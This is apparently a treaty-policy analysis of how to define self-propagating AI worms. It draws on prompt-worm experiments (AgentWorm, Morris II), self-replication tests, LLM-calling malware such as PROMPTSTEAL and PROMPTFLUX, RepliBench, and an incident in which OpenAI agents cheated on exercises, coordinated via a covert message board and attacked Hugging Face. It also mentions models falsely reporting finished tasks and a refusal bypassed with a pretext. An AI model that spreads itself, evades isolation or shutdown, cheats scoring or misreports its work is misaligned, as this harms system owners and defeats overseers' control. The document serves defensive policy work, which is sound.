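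Even two copies of one model may not have identical files. The Toronto team used a quantised model, whose numbers are stored with less precision so that it fits on one GPU. This rounding changes nearly every number in the file but usually changes the model's behaviour only a little. If a worm carried a more heavily rounded version to smaller machines, a strict comparison of the files would not count that version as a copy, even though it did the same work.

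Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that security analysts should examine the whole system of model, harness, memory and permissions, because a hostile instruction may sit in any of them. In his example, an organisation replaces a suspect model but leaves a malicious add-on in place. This is a persuasive argument against defining self-propagation by any single component. It does not supply a replacement definition, however, because a treaty that covered only copies of the whole system would be very easy to evade by leaving one part behind.

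### The same instructions

If the code, harness and model can all change, only a purpose written in words may continue from one instance to the next. The online essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents of this kind, which would copy a personality and its instructions rather than model weights, because weight files are very large and some laboratories now guard against their theft. A reader's comment on the essay adds that such an agent could change its prompt at will, and could switch models or harnesses almost as easily.

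Prompts that copy themselves already exist in laboratories. Researchers demonstrated the first well-known one, Morris II, in 2024 and named it after the 1988 Morris worm. It was text in an e-mail that caused AI e-mail assistants to copy it into messages they sent, spreading it to other people's assistants. The text did not take lasting control of any assistant.

Zhang and colleagues went further with AgentWorm, which they tested on unmodified OpenClaw assistants. The attack text gets an assistant to add it to a settings file that the assistant reads every time it starts. The assistant then follows the added instructions, including one to pass them on to other assistants in shared chats. They tried five models, three ways of delivering the text and three kinds of harmful instruction. In 63% of 2,250 trials, the assistant saved the text, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. With adapted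 wording, the attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a framework from a different group.

The wording of the instructions weakened a little each time one assistant wrote them out for the next, and a coordinator's directive turned into a peer's suggestion. These chains lasted 3.0 steps on average, out of a possible five. Two other routes avoided the problem because the text did not pass through the assistants. In one, each assistant shared a link to a web page that held the instructions, and chains averaged 4.1 steps. In the other, each assistant recommended an add-on package from a public marketplace, and chains averaged 4.8 steps, the longest of the three, even though no assistant sent the worm itself to anyone.

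A test that required identical wording would fail at the first paraphrase. Zha and Wang instead describe a worm in which an agent saves the attacker's text "or a semantically equivalent derivative". For a treaty, equivalent meaning is a better test than exact wording. It is also in some ways easier to apply than the comparison of programs that Cohen proved impossible in general, because a panel of people can read two short texts and judge whether they ask for the same thing. Reasonable panels would still disagree about later copies in which a command has become a vague hint. The test is also of little use for agents with ordinary instructions, since thousands of agents are told to "keep the network running" without being copies of one another.

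### What counts as a place to spread to

Halstead and Righetti define a worm as software that spreads between computers, and most definitions are similar. This wording works only if people agree on what counts as a separate computer. In the Toronto experiment, the 33 hosts were simulated machines on the laboratory's own servers. Someone who counted only physical machines would conclude that the worm had travelled much less than the paper reports. The same reading would exempt spread between two companies' rented virtual machines on one server in a commercial data centre, although it would look like a break-in to both companies.

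Counting every simulated machine as a separate computer would make the definition too broad. On one Toronto host, the agent created a container, a closed-off compartment that shares the host's operating system, and started its copy inside it. Programmers routinely create and delete containers. If each one counted as a computer, an agent that started ten on its owner's laptop would count as having spread to ten computers.

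A copy can also occupy several machines. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that Anthropic researchers ran one open-weight model jointly across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, none of which held the whole model. The boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or roughly a short sentence a minute. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) quotes an engineering professor, Varun Chandrasekaran, who cautions that nobody had independently verified the work. If the result holds up, such a copy would need a group of devices each time it reproduced, so a definition that refers to "a machine" becoming a source of further spread would not quite fit. Changing the wording to "a machine or group of machines" would fix this.

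Self-copying prompts are harder to fit into a definition. In the AgentWorm tests, every assistant ran on the same physical machine, with separate settings and no shared files, so nothing went from one computer to another. In ordinary use, each assistant would probably belong to a different person and run on that person's computer. The copied text also does not break into any computer. Zha and Wang's attacker can only place words where an agent will read them, and the agents then do things their owners have already allowed, such as editing their own files and posting messages. An infected agent does not have to choose a victim, since posting in a shared channel is enough.

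The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 shows the same difficulty without any prompts. It spread through npm, a public library of ready-made JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched for the developer's publishing credentials and used them to publish infected versions of the developer's other packages. People who downloaded those packages could then be infected too. Matsuoka counts package worms among the incidents that have already happened outside laboratories.

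Shai-Hulud spread by using valid accounts to publish infected packages, which victims' computers later downloaded. It did not attack those computers over a network. Any computer might download an infected package, but the worm could publish more only where it found a developer's credentials. Because it ran on developers' computers, a lawyer could describe it as moving from one computer to another, but that description leaves out the accounts and packages that an investigator would put in the propagation tree. A definition that recognises only computers would force the investigator to reconstruct which laptop had infected which, often without the necessary records.

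Drafters could list the places: computers, virtual machines, user accounts, software packages, AI agents. A list is clear, but somebody will invent a place that is not on it. Drafters could instead define a place by who controls it, for example as any system, account or agent controlled by a different person or organisation from the one before. Two companies' virtual machines would then be separate places even on one server, and so would two people's assistants. Ten containers on one person's laptop would be a single place. But this wording ignores spread inside one organisation. The whole Toronto network imitated a single company, so the worm would never have left one place, which cannot be the right result. A workable clause probably needs to count both separate machines under one owner and separate owners on one machine.

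### The same function

The remaining test looks at what the new instance can do, not at which parts it shares with the original. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses a version of it in RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents can replicate. In the Recursive Replication task, described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an agent must place copies of itself on a network of machines, and the assessors look at "whether that copy can then do the same task". Under a treaty, if one instance has put a new instance in a second place, the new one might count as a copy if it can put another in a third place without the operator doing it instead.

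The rewritten Toronto copies pass this test, and so do Palisade Research's agents with a borrowed model, which could repeat the attack on a new target. The test also captures why worms are worrying, as an accident in Toronto illustrates. In one run, which the team left out of its results, the researchers mistakenly included the test network's administration passwords with the worm, and the agents used them to spread quickly. The team shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which spread through the network again.

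AgentWorm shows why the clause must specify which function a copy has to share with its parent. Some infected assistants refused to carry out the harmful command when they restarted but still passed the text to others. Zhang and colleagues call these assistants "asymptomatic carriers". If a copy had to do everything its parent did, the carriers would not count, although they keep spreading the worm. For a ban on self-propagation, the required function should be spreading.

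The ability to spread also comes in degrees. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of Palisade Research's attempts, but the agent it left behind ran on a Qwen model, and Qwen models attacking on their own succeeded in between 6% and 33%. No percentage in a treaty would settle well whether a copy that fails nine times in ten "can" spread, particularly as most Toronto attacks failed too. This is another reason for a clause to say "does" instead of "can". If some of the new instances did spread further, the chain as a whole propagates itself, and nobody has to measure the ability of the last copies, which may have had no targets left. How many steps the chain must have taken is a separate question.

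A third complication concerns chains in which parent and copy differ by design. Suppose one program runs on laptops and another on servers. Each infected laptop infects on average 0.5 further laptops and 0.6 servers, and each infected server infects 0.5 further servers and 0.6 laptops. Neither program could sustain itself among its own kind, but every infected machine infects 1.1 others in total, so the outbreak grows. Matsuoka calculates a growth factor of 1.092 for a hypothetical case of this type with two classes of agent. Isolating the agents and clearing their stored instructions reduces it to 0.381. Under a clause that counts only copies of the same kind, both programs would appear to be dying out. The function test covers this case, provided that "spread" means causing further infections of either kind.

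Applied to the eight cases, the function test gives clearer answers than a comparison of parts.

| Case | Parts that match in parent and copy | Same function? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Worm with built-in exploits | Code | Yes |
| 2. Worm that carries its own model | Weights, and usually harness and instructions; the code may change | Yes |
| 3. Malware that queries a hosted model | Harness and instructions; the weights never move | Yes |
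| 4. Remote model that installs a smaller one | Perhaps harness and instructions | Only if the smaller model can spread |
| 5. Sub-agents that start none | Possibly all | No |
| 6. Operator's central server | None, since it makes no copy | No |
| 7. Self-copying prompt | Instructions, often in new words | Yes, if an assistant counts as a place |
| 8. Authorised test or cluster manager | Possibly all | Often yes |

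The main objection, in the last row, is that ordinary software constantly copies itself from computer to computer. A cluster manager may install its own program on a new computer, which can then help to add others. In some office systems, each computer that receives an update can pass it to the next. A clause that used only the function test would forbid both.

Guan and colleagues' own account strengthens the objection. They describe the copying stage of their worm as "software deployment", and gave the agent tools that package the code, install its dependencies and start it. With those tools, copying worked on 88% of the machines the worm had captured. A system administrator does the same job with similar tools. The worm was hostile only because of an earlier step, when it took control of a machine without its owner's permission.

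The function test can therefore show that spread sustains itself, but only the lack of the owner's consent makes it hostile. The two elements are easy to apply together in most of the eight cases. The prompt that passes between assistants is harder, because each owner did allow the assistant to read messages, edit its settings and post in the chat. If a clause depends on whether the owner permitted each action, this worm may be lawful throughout. The clause should instead depend on whether the owner agreed to receive the new instance and to pass it on.

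## Malware that calls a hosted model

The language models that are best at breaking into computers are far too large for most of the machines an attacker would want to enter. An attacker can get round this by leaving the model on a server and spreading only a small program that queries it. This is case 3. The program works in a loop:

1. It starts on a captured machine and gathers a description of its situation, such as the operating system and the files or other computers within reach.
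2. It sends the description to the model over the internet, along with a prompt that its author wrote in advance and an API key, a code that tells the provider which account is paying.
3. The model returns text, usually a command or a piece of code.
4. The program runs that text without anyone checking it, and may send the result back as the next query.

This loop does not require the program to spread. The program becomes a worm only if it puts a copy of itself on another computer and the copy starts the same loop.

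### Whether the program propagates "itself"

A state accused of releasing a worm that calls a hosted model could claim that nothing had copied itself, because the model that made every decision stayed in a data centre. Without access to that model, the copies of the program could not work out what to do next and would sit idle.

A definition that excluded malware because it does not copy the model it calls would exclude too much, since every program depends on things it does not copy. WannaCry, for example, could not have run without Windows. Some of the worms that Weaver and colleagues classified also depended on outside servers, which they queried to find victims. WannaCry's copies tried to reach a web address before they did anything else, and WannaCry was still a worm. A copy that can reach the model can spread as its parent did, so it passes the function test.

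Case 3 is harder to distinguish from case 6, the operator's central server. Ordinary remote-controlled malware also contacts a server, receives commands and runs them. If the operator connects that server to a language model, the network traffic may look much the same as in case 3. The model's location does not distinguish the two cases, and the path of the attack may not either, because an intruder often attacks each new machine from the last one captured.

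The remaining difference is whether a person started each attack. A state could blur this difference by describing the model's answers as its own orders, since its server sent them. The treaty therefore needs a clause stating that a command generated by a model does not count as a decision by the operator. Halstead and Righetti's test is whether the attacker had to compromise each system separately, and without such a clause it might excuse any worm whose model ran on the attacker's premises.

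### What Google found in real malware

The best public evidence on malware that calls a hosted model comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which describes several programs that used a language model while running.

PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest example of malware that runs commands written by a hosted model. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using it against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator while it queried Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, through a service run by Hugging Face. The model wrote commands to collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents to one place. PROMPTSTEAL ran these commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model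 in a live operation. Google's account describes no spreading, so PROMPTSTEAL was a spying tool and not a worm.

PROMPTFLUX is the only one of these programs that the report describes as trying to spread. According to a summary table, it "attempts to spread by copying itself to removable drives and mapped network shares", meaning devices such as USB sticks and folders that several computers share. But according to the detailed account, the malware's developer had switched off some unfinished features, and the program could not yet compromise a victim's network or device. The team concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing. The evidence shows that somebody wrote a spreading function, but not that the program ever spread. Copying a file to a shared folder also does not normally start it on anyone else's computer.

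PROMPTFLUX queried Google's Gemini for new versions of its own code that antivirus software would not recognise, and one variant was meant to request a complete rewrite every hour. Each rewritten version was to keep the key and the instructions for requesting the next one. The report does not describe Gemini choosing the drives or copying files to them. Had the program worked, its method of spreading would have been an old one, and only its use of a model for disguise would have been new.

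PROMPTFLUX also shows why a treaty should not identify an agent by its model. Its code specified whichever version of Gemini Flash was the latest, so Google could have replaced the model without any change to the malware. A definition based on the model would then have treated the same file as two different agents.

The other programs in the report did not spread, as far as Google describes them. PromptLock, ransomware that the team classed as a proof of concept, used a model to write scripts for searching, stealing and encrypting files. Criminals did use QUIETVAULT, which stole login tokens for npm and for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. An attacker could have used the npm tokens to spread a worm the way Shai-Hulud spread, but the report does not describe anyone doing so.

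Later reports show attackers using more AI but do not establish that a worm of this type exists outside laboratories. In February, the team's follow-up, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), found that attackers were using AI to speed up reconnaissance, deception and malware writing. In October, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the security company Bitsight had found criminal forums selling an autonomous hacking tool that ran on stolen keys. Scanning for weaknesses is often the first stage of an attack, but a tool can scan computers without copying itself to them.

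### Which model gave the orders, and which one moved

Laboratory experiments have gone further than the malware. News reports often describe them all as AI copying itself, but only some copied the model that issued the instructions. In others, that model stayed on a server and installed a different one.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the earliest of these tests. For *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they told two agents to "replicate yourself" and did not intervene. The agent using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials, and the one using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B succeeded in nine. Their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems succeeded. One of the 11 used a model with only 14 billion parameters, which is small enough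 to run on a personal computer.

In the Fudan tests, the model giving the orders was also the one copied, so the tests are good evidence of self-replication but provide little evidence about self-propagation. An online commentary, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, lists the researchers' conditions for success, which include that the new system have the same functions as the original, keep running and be separate from it. The conditions do not require the model to break into a computer or use one that belongs to somebody else. The commentary also points to statistical gaps and describes the process as little more than copying and running files, writing simple scripts and checking for errors. It still accepts that the ability is plausibly proven, and predicts that later models will have it too.

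In May 2026, Palisade Research added the step of breaking into the target machine. The 81% success rate for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 is the figure most likely to mislead a drafter, because it measures how often Opus could break into a machine, then install and start another company's model, Qwen.

Only Palisade's Qwen agents copied the model that was directing them. Palisade Research reports that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so in 6% to 19% of attempts, depending on the type of weakness, and that the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%. Fudan and Palisade both tested whether agents could copy themselves when told to, so neither result shows that an agent would do so unprompted.

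Palisade also built a simulator that extrapolates its results to an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve simulated hours, or one doubling about every 53 minutes. Replicas running on Qwen would probably have to query Opus to match its success rate. The worm would then belong to case 3, and Anthropic could cut it off.

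Anthropic's October 2026 experiment separates the two models most clearly. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models are capable of end to end replication" in simplified tests. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters and a file larger than a terabyte. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers ran eight simulated Android devices on Google's cloud, each with a maintenance connection left open without a password. They ran GLM-5.2 on a separate server because the devices could not hold it. The agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven devices in the fifth.

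The model it installed on each device was Llama 3.1 8B, about a ninetieth of GLM-5.2's size. GLM-5.2 issued all the commands and was never copied. Anthropic also tested other open-weight models, and none completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The researchers had given these models a way to query a larger model for help, but the weaker models could not use it well because they still had to determine when to query it and what to request.

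Tom's Hardware concludes that the experiment does not show a small model copying itself across consumer hardware. But CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* reports that stronger models are already capable of "end-to-end replication", which a reader would naturally take to mean that the models copy themselves.

### A rule that requires copied weights

Some drafters will still want to limit a ban to agents that carry their weights with them, and there is official precedent for treating weights as central. AISI built RepliBench around four abilities: obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, installing a copy on other computers, and keeping it running there for a long time.

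The best argument for the rule is that such an agent would be the hardest to stop. A worm that depends on one server stops when that server is shut down, but a replicator that runs on the devices it captures has, as Zhou and Freeman put it, "no centralized point to shut off". Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also expected that copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights around a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic.

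The word "copied" doesn't specify whose weights, though. If an agent must copy its *own* weights, the rule misses Palisade's 81% result and the whole Anthropic experiment. If copying any model's weights is enough, the rule covers both but still misses case 3, in which no weights move. Drafters who chose the broader reading would also have to account for how the file arrives. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could download its weights again from a public library instead of bringing them from the last victim. An accused state could then say that the captured machine had fetched a published file, as thousands of programmers do every day.

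The rule would also ban worms that run a model on captured machines but permit worms that query a hosted model, which are more practical. Anthropic estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that a model with 9 billion parameters would need 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on cheap Android TV boxes. Two million captured boxes would together provide about as much inference as 40 data-centre GPUs. A worm that queries a hosted model skips the set-up and can use a far stronger model from its first minute on a machine.

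This balance may change quickly. Zhou and Freeman project that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 in their tests by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. The projection is based on general ability and does not show whether the hardware is fast enough. But if it is roughly right, an attacker could soon choose either design, and a clause that covered only one would push development towards the other.

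### A rule about queries made while spreading

The opposite approach is to ban any malware that queries a model while it spreads. This covers case 3, as well as the Palisade and Anthropic designs if anyone used them on computers without the owners' consent. It is also easy to understand, and Scharre and Lamberth found that this mattered in earlier agreements.

A definition that covers any malware that calls a hosted model would also cover a conventional worm that makes a trivial query. Suppose someone released WannaCry again with one addition, a request to a chatbot to translate the ransom note into the victim's language. The worm would find and enter computers exactly as it did in 2017, yet it would now violate a treaty on AI agents. Two equally destructive worms would have different legal status because one requested a translation, and a state could stay within the rules by translating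 the note in advance.

"While spreading" also leaves unclear what the query must contribute. PROMPTFLUX was meant to copy itself to shared folders and to query Gemini for help disguising itself. A lawyer could correctly argue either that the disguise helped it spread by keeping copies alive for longer, or that the copying would have gone ahead without Gemini.

The problem is worse for the most likely design, a hybrid that Tom's Hardware describes in which conventional code handles routine steps and a model takes over only when something unexpected happens. If the clause applies to each infection separately, and such a worm enters nine machines with built-in methods and uses the model on the tenth, an investigator would find one violation and nine ordinary crimes. Two other programs in Google's report cause smaller problems with the verb "query". QUIETVAULT started the victim's own AI tool,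 so someone defending its use could argue that the tool made the query. FRUITSHELL, which gives an attacker remote access, contains text meant to mislead AI security software but, as Google describes it, requests nothing from a model.

A better test would be whether the model's output was necessary to the spread. The drafters could require that a model chose the targets, worked out the way in, or got the new copy running, and that the spread would have stopped or been much smaller without this help. Even rare queries can have a large effect. A worm whose fixed code infects 0.8 further machines from each one it captures dies out after about five machines on average. If occasional help from a model raises the figure to 1.2, the outbreak can keep growing.

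The four rules lead to different results for the same programs. In each row of the table, the program is assumed to enter computers without their owners' consent.

| Program | Copies its own weights | Copies any weights | Queries a model while spreading | Needs the model's output to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen agent that installs Qwen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 agent that installs Qwen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
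| GLM-5.2 agent that installs Llama 3.1 8B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small program that queries a hosted model for its way into each machine | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| PROMPTFLUX, if its spreading function worked | No | No | Arguable | Probably not |
| WannaCry with a translated ransom note | No | No | Yes | No |

The last rule has a serious weakness because it requires investigators to judge what a worm would have done without its model, and the worm's author can make that harder by including built-in methods that might have worked. The provider's query records could help, where they exist. Drafters could avoid the question by banning all hostile self-propagation, whether or not AI directs it. That would cover every row in the table and the original WannaCry. But it would also ask governments to give up a kind of weapon that some of them may already have, and the treaty would no longer be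 about AI.

### Who can switch the model off

Where the model runs matters less for whether malware is self-propagating than for who can stop it. A commercial provider can refuse a request, close an account or revoke a key. When Google Threat Intelligence Group found PROMPTFLUX, Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. The malware's author had written the key into the program, so revoking that key would cut off every copy that carried it from the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) likewise describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, sharing intelligence with the authorities where it thought this appropriate.

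Providers do not always notice misuse in time to stop an attack. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that thieves used a key belonging to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for three weeks. WannaCry did its damage in seven hours. A provider would probably notice thousands of infected machines sharing one key sooner than it would notice one thief, but a worm's copies need not share a key. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a design that Anthropic calls an API-based replicator, which steals credentials for commercial AI services and uses them for its own inference. If each new victim supplied a new account, the provider would have to cut off its own customers one at a time to stop the worm.

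The content of the queries may not reveal the worm either. PROMPTSTEAL requested commands to list a computer's details and copy documents into a folder, which a system administrator might also want. Models refuse some requests, but Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a hacker who got past a refusal by claiming to be in a hacking competition.

Open-weight models weaken the provider's control further. Hugging Face could close the accounts that PROMPTSTEAL used, but APT28 could load the same Qwen file on its own server or on one rented under a false name. No model provider would then be checking the queries. If a state ran the model on its own server, without an outside hosting company, other governments could block traffic to the server once they found it, but they could not order anyone to turn it off.

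A state might even use its off switch as a defence. If a treaty defined the forbidden agent as one that its operator can no longer stop, a worm that depended on a military server would be lawful as long as the server's owner could shut it down, even if the owner let it spread to hospitals. A definition should therefore not require loss of control. The off switch also makes this design more attractive to a cautious military, because it reduces the risk that the worm will get back into its owner's networks. However, the retaliation system that Dubber and Lazar fear would have to work after an enemy had cut it off from home, so it would need to carry its weights or run on captured machines.

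A clause can cover both designs by stating that it applies wherever the model runs. The parties could also agree that each would require any company hosting a model on its territory to cut off an account on credible notice that a spreading program was using it. A state that hosted the model itself would have to shut off its own server. But a government that received such a notice from a rival would want to see evidence before acting, and the rival might be unwilling to reveal how it had traced the queries.

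## Agents that start other agents on remote machines

A hosting company notified of a spreading program would have to find it among its customers' ordinary work, much of which looks similar. For example, an agent requests a new machine and starts a second agent there, and the second agent may request a machine of its own. In Case 5, an agent starts sub-agents on other people's machines, but those sub-agents start no others. This case lies between routine activity and a worm.

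### Why agents start other agents

An agent given a large job often starts several sub-agents, gives each a part and collects the results. Each sub-agent may get its own virtual machine, so that its mistakes stay there and no two agents overwrite each other's files. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines by the minute, and customers' software creates and deletes them without anyone approving each one.

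In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers started 45 agents, each on its own virtual machine, and told them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could talk to each other on a shared forum. The group that used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group processed about four times as much text and found roughly half of its flaws in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Still, results like these explain why companies will want to run many agents at once. People started these 45 agents, but an agent with permission to rent machines could have done it.

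A ban on agents starting agents on other machines would therefore forbid a normal way of working. In the routine cases, whoever controls the machines has agreed to have agents started on them.

### The consent test

Under a consent test, starting an agent on a new machine counts towards self-propagation only if the machine's owner did not allow it. Lack of consent is easier to prove than an attacker's intent because the victim usually holds the evidence. The hard part is deciding who the owner is and what counts as permission.

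On a rented cloud server, the cloud company owns the physical computer and a customer controls the virtual machine that runs on it. If the customer's agent starts another agent there, both have agreed to it, the company through its terms of service and the customer by making the request. If an intruder breaks into the virtual machine, the company's own systems may be unaffected. A treaty clause should therefore refer to whoever has the right to decide what runs on the machine, because a clause that referred only to the computer's owner might identify the wrong victim.

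Agents started other agents on remote machines during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agents reached the internet partly through a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. Someone had hacked the customer, so the agents could run code in the sandbox without compromising any of Modal's infrastructure, and only the customer could complain of a break-in.

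Stolen cloud credentials are a harder case, because the thief may not enter any existing machine. Suppose an agent logs in with a real customer's key and orders ten new servers to run more agents, and the cloud company's system accepts the order. A government accused of the attack could argue that the company let the agents in and that the customer had no machines to invade. Drafters can close this gap by stating that an order placed with stolen credentials is not the customer's order, so nobody with the right to consent has consented.

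An agent might also rent a server under a false name. AISI's *RepliBench* includes tasks of this kind, such as opening a cloud account and producing a selfie and a forged identity document for an identity check. Consent that a company gives to a person who does not exist should not count. But an agent that rents servers honestly would pass the consent test no matter how many copies it started, even if its operator had lost control of it. This would be alarming, but the gap is tolerable in a treaty about attacks on other people's computers, because the hosting company can turn off the servers it rents out.

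Some users agree without understanding what they are agreeing to. A free game's terms of use might let its maker run "background agents" on the player's computer and install them on other devices in the home, and the player might click "agree" without reading the terms. A state could build a large network this way through a front company and later produce a record of every click. If a violation depended on what each player understood, it would be almost impossible to establish, because investigators cannot see what somebody knew. They can read the request, so a clause could recognise consent only if the request plainly stated that an agent would run on the machine, who it would run for, and whether it would spread to other machines.

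Consent exempts the cluster manager and the penetration test in case 8, but a program is not a worm just because it runs without consent. Someone who breaks into one laptop and installs spyware that doesn't spread also acts without consent.

### The generations test

The missing element is whether the newly started agent starts others. An attacker might capture 20 machines by launching every attack from their own server. The propagation tree then has the server in the middle and 20 branches, and all 20 machines belong to the first generation. Alternatively, the server might capture two machines, each of which captures two more, and so on, which puts the twentieth machine in the fourth generation.

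The two attacks may do the same immediate harm, but they grow differently afterwards. Assume that an attacking machine needs one hour to capture another, every attempt works and targets never run out.

| Hours | One server makes every attack | Each captured machine captures one more and stops | Every captured machine keeps attacking, as does the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 captured | 5 | 31 |
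| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

A server that captures *k* machines an hour has *kt* of them after *t* hours. If every captured machine attacks at the same rate, each generation adds new attackers and the total is (1 + *k*)<sup>*t*</sup> − 1. Growth of this kind produced the 13,000 replicas that The Decoder reported from Palisade Research's twelve-hour simulation. A lone source making one copy every 53 minutes would have made 13 in that time. Real outbreaks fall well short of such figures because attacks fail and targets run out.

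The middle column of the table shows that generations alone do not produce rapid growth, since a chain of 20 machines is 20 generations deep and grows no faster than the single server. But a chain can keep spreading from its last machine after the first is shut down, whereas shutting down a lone server stops its spread, although agents it has already started may go on doing damage. A second generation is therefore worth forbidding even when the outbreak is slow.

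Counting generations, like checking for consent, is not enough on its own, because a company's agents may lawfully start sub-agents that start more sub-agents. Together, the two tests describe a worm fairly well, as an agent that reaches a machine without consent and from there starts another agent on a further machine, also without consent. In case 5 nobody consented, but the spread ends after one generation, so it would be an intrusion and not self-propagation.

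### Where to set the threshold

The lowest possible threshold is a second generation. A drafter might prefer a third or fourth, because one extra step could be an accident or a misreading of the evidence, and a long chain is better evidence of design. But each extra generation the treaty allows lets an attacker capture many more machines. If every machine captures 50 others, one generation yields 50 machines, two yield 2,550 and three yield 127,550. Under a clause that forbade only the third generation, a state could have its software count generations and stop after two.

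The clause could better allow for accidents by keeping the threshold at two generations but requiring a minimum number of machines in the second, perhaps ten. A state could then stop at nine machines without violating the treaty, but it would gain little by doing so.

A state that stops after the first generation keeps more power than the table shows, because it can launch from many servers at once. It could openly rent a thousand servers and start an agent on each. If each agent captured 20 machines, the state would have 20,000 victims, and no victim's machine would have attacked another. The clause must therefore state where the count begins, which should be the first machine whose owner has not consented. If the count began with the operator's first computer, the rented servers would be the first generation and the victims the second, and the state would be in breach for a thousand ordinary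 intrusions carried out in parallel.

Using rented servers has drawbacks for the state. The servers may leave payment records, and defenders can block them once they are known. The attack would also stop spreading if an enemy cut the servers off, so the design is unsuitable for the automatic retaliation that Dubber and Lazar fear. Many computers inside a company's network accept connections only from other computers in that network, so an outside server cannot reach them directly.

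An attacker could try to get round this last limit by having a captured machine find and break into its neighbour, then having the central server send the command that starts the new agent. Technically, no captured machine would have started an agent. A clause should therefore cover a captured machine that finds or enters the next target, even if another computer sends the final command. That wording alone would also catch a human intruder who routes each attack through the most recently captured machine, so it works only alongside a rule about who directed the attack.

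### RepliBench as a working version of the test

The Recursive Replication task in AISI's RepliBench is already a practical form of the generations test. A copy (a running set of model weights with an agent script) must be able to repeat what its parent did, so the task measures whether an agent can reach a second generation, the threshold suggested above. The task does not involve consent, because AISI runs it in its own closed environment.

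In April 2025 AISI published results for seven leading models. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. When AISI used only the hardest versions, this fell to 9 groups. Models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by renting it, but struggled to install themselves on it and stay there. AISI gives Recursive Replication as an example of a task in these weaker areas.

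AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives more recent figures for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. These averages include easier skills and are weak evidence about recursion in particular. AISI still found models weakest at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access, and thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

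Later results are less reassuring. In Palisade Research's May 2026 experiments, Anthropic's Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5 in none, while their successors, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, succeeded far more often. This suggests that the step on which models were weakest in 2025 soon became much easier for them. The targets were deliberately vulnerable, however, so the results do not show how agents would fare against a defended company.

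RepliBench would still be a poor way to decide whether a state had broken a treaty, because it measures ability. Some of the models AISI tested reported finishing tasks when they had done nothing, and others refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. A government could cite a low score as proof that its agent could not spread when the agent had merely not tried. AISI claims only that a model that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, and that a model that passes them all might still fail to. Treaty investigators could apply RepliBench's check on the copy to what an agent did in an actual attack.

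### Recruitment in the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face attack is the most important real case for these tests because so many agents took part. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work.

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some had mistakenly been given unsolvable exercises and began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one agent used the store to set up a message board. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on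 Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the exercises were scored.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the board's founder handed its work to "a fresh, better-resourced successor" as its own computing budget ran down. According to Wijk and colleagues, the successor was another agent from the same exercises that came across the board about ten hours after the board was created, so the founder had not started it. The founder gave it a file of research. While active, the successor sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. The resulting hierarchy consisted of tasks assigned among agents that were already running.

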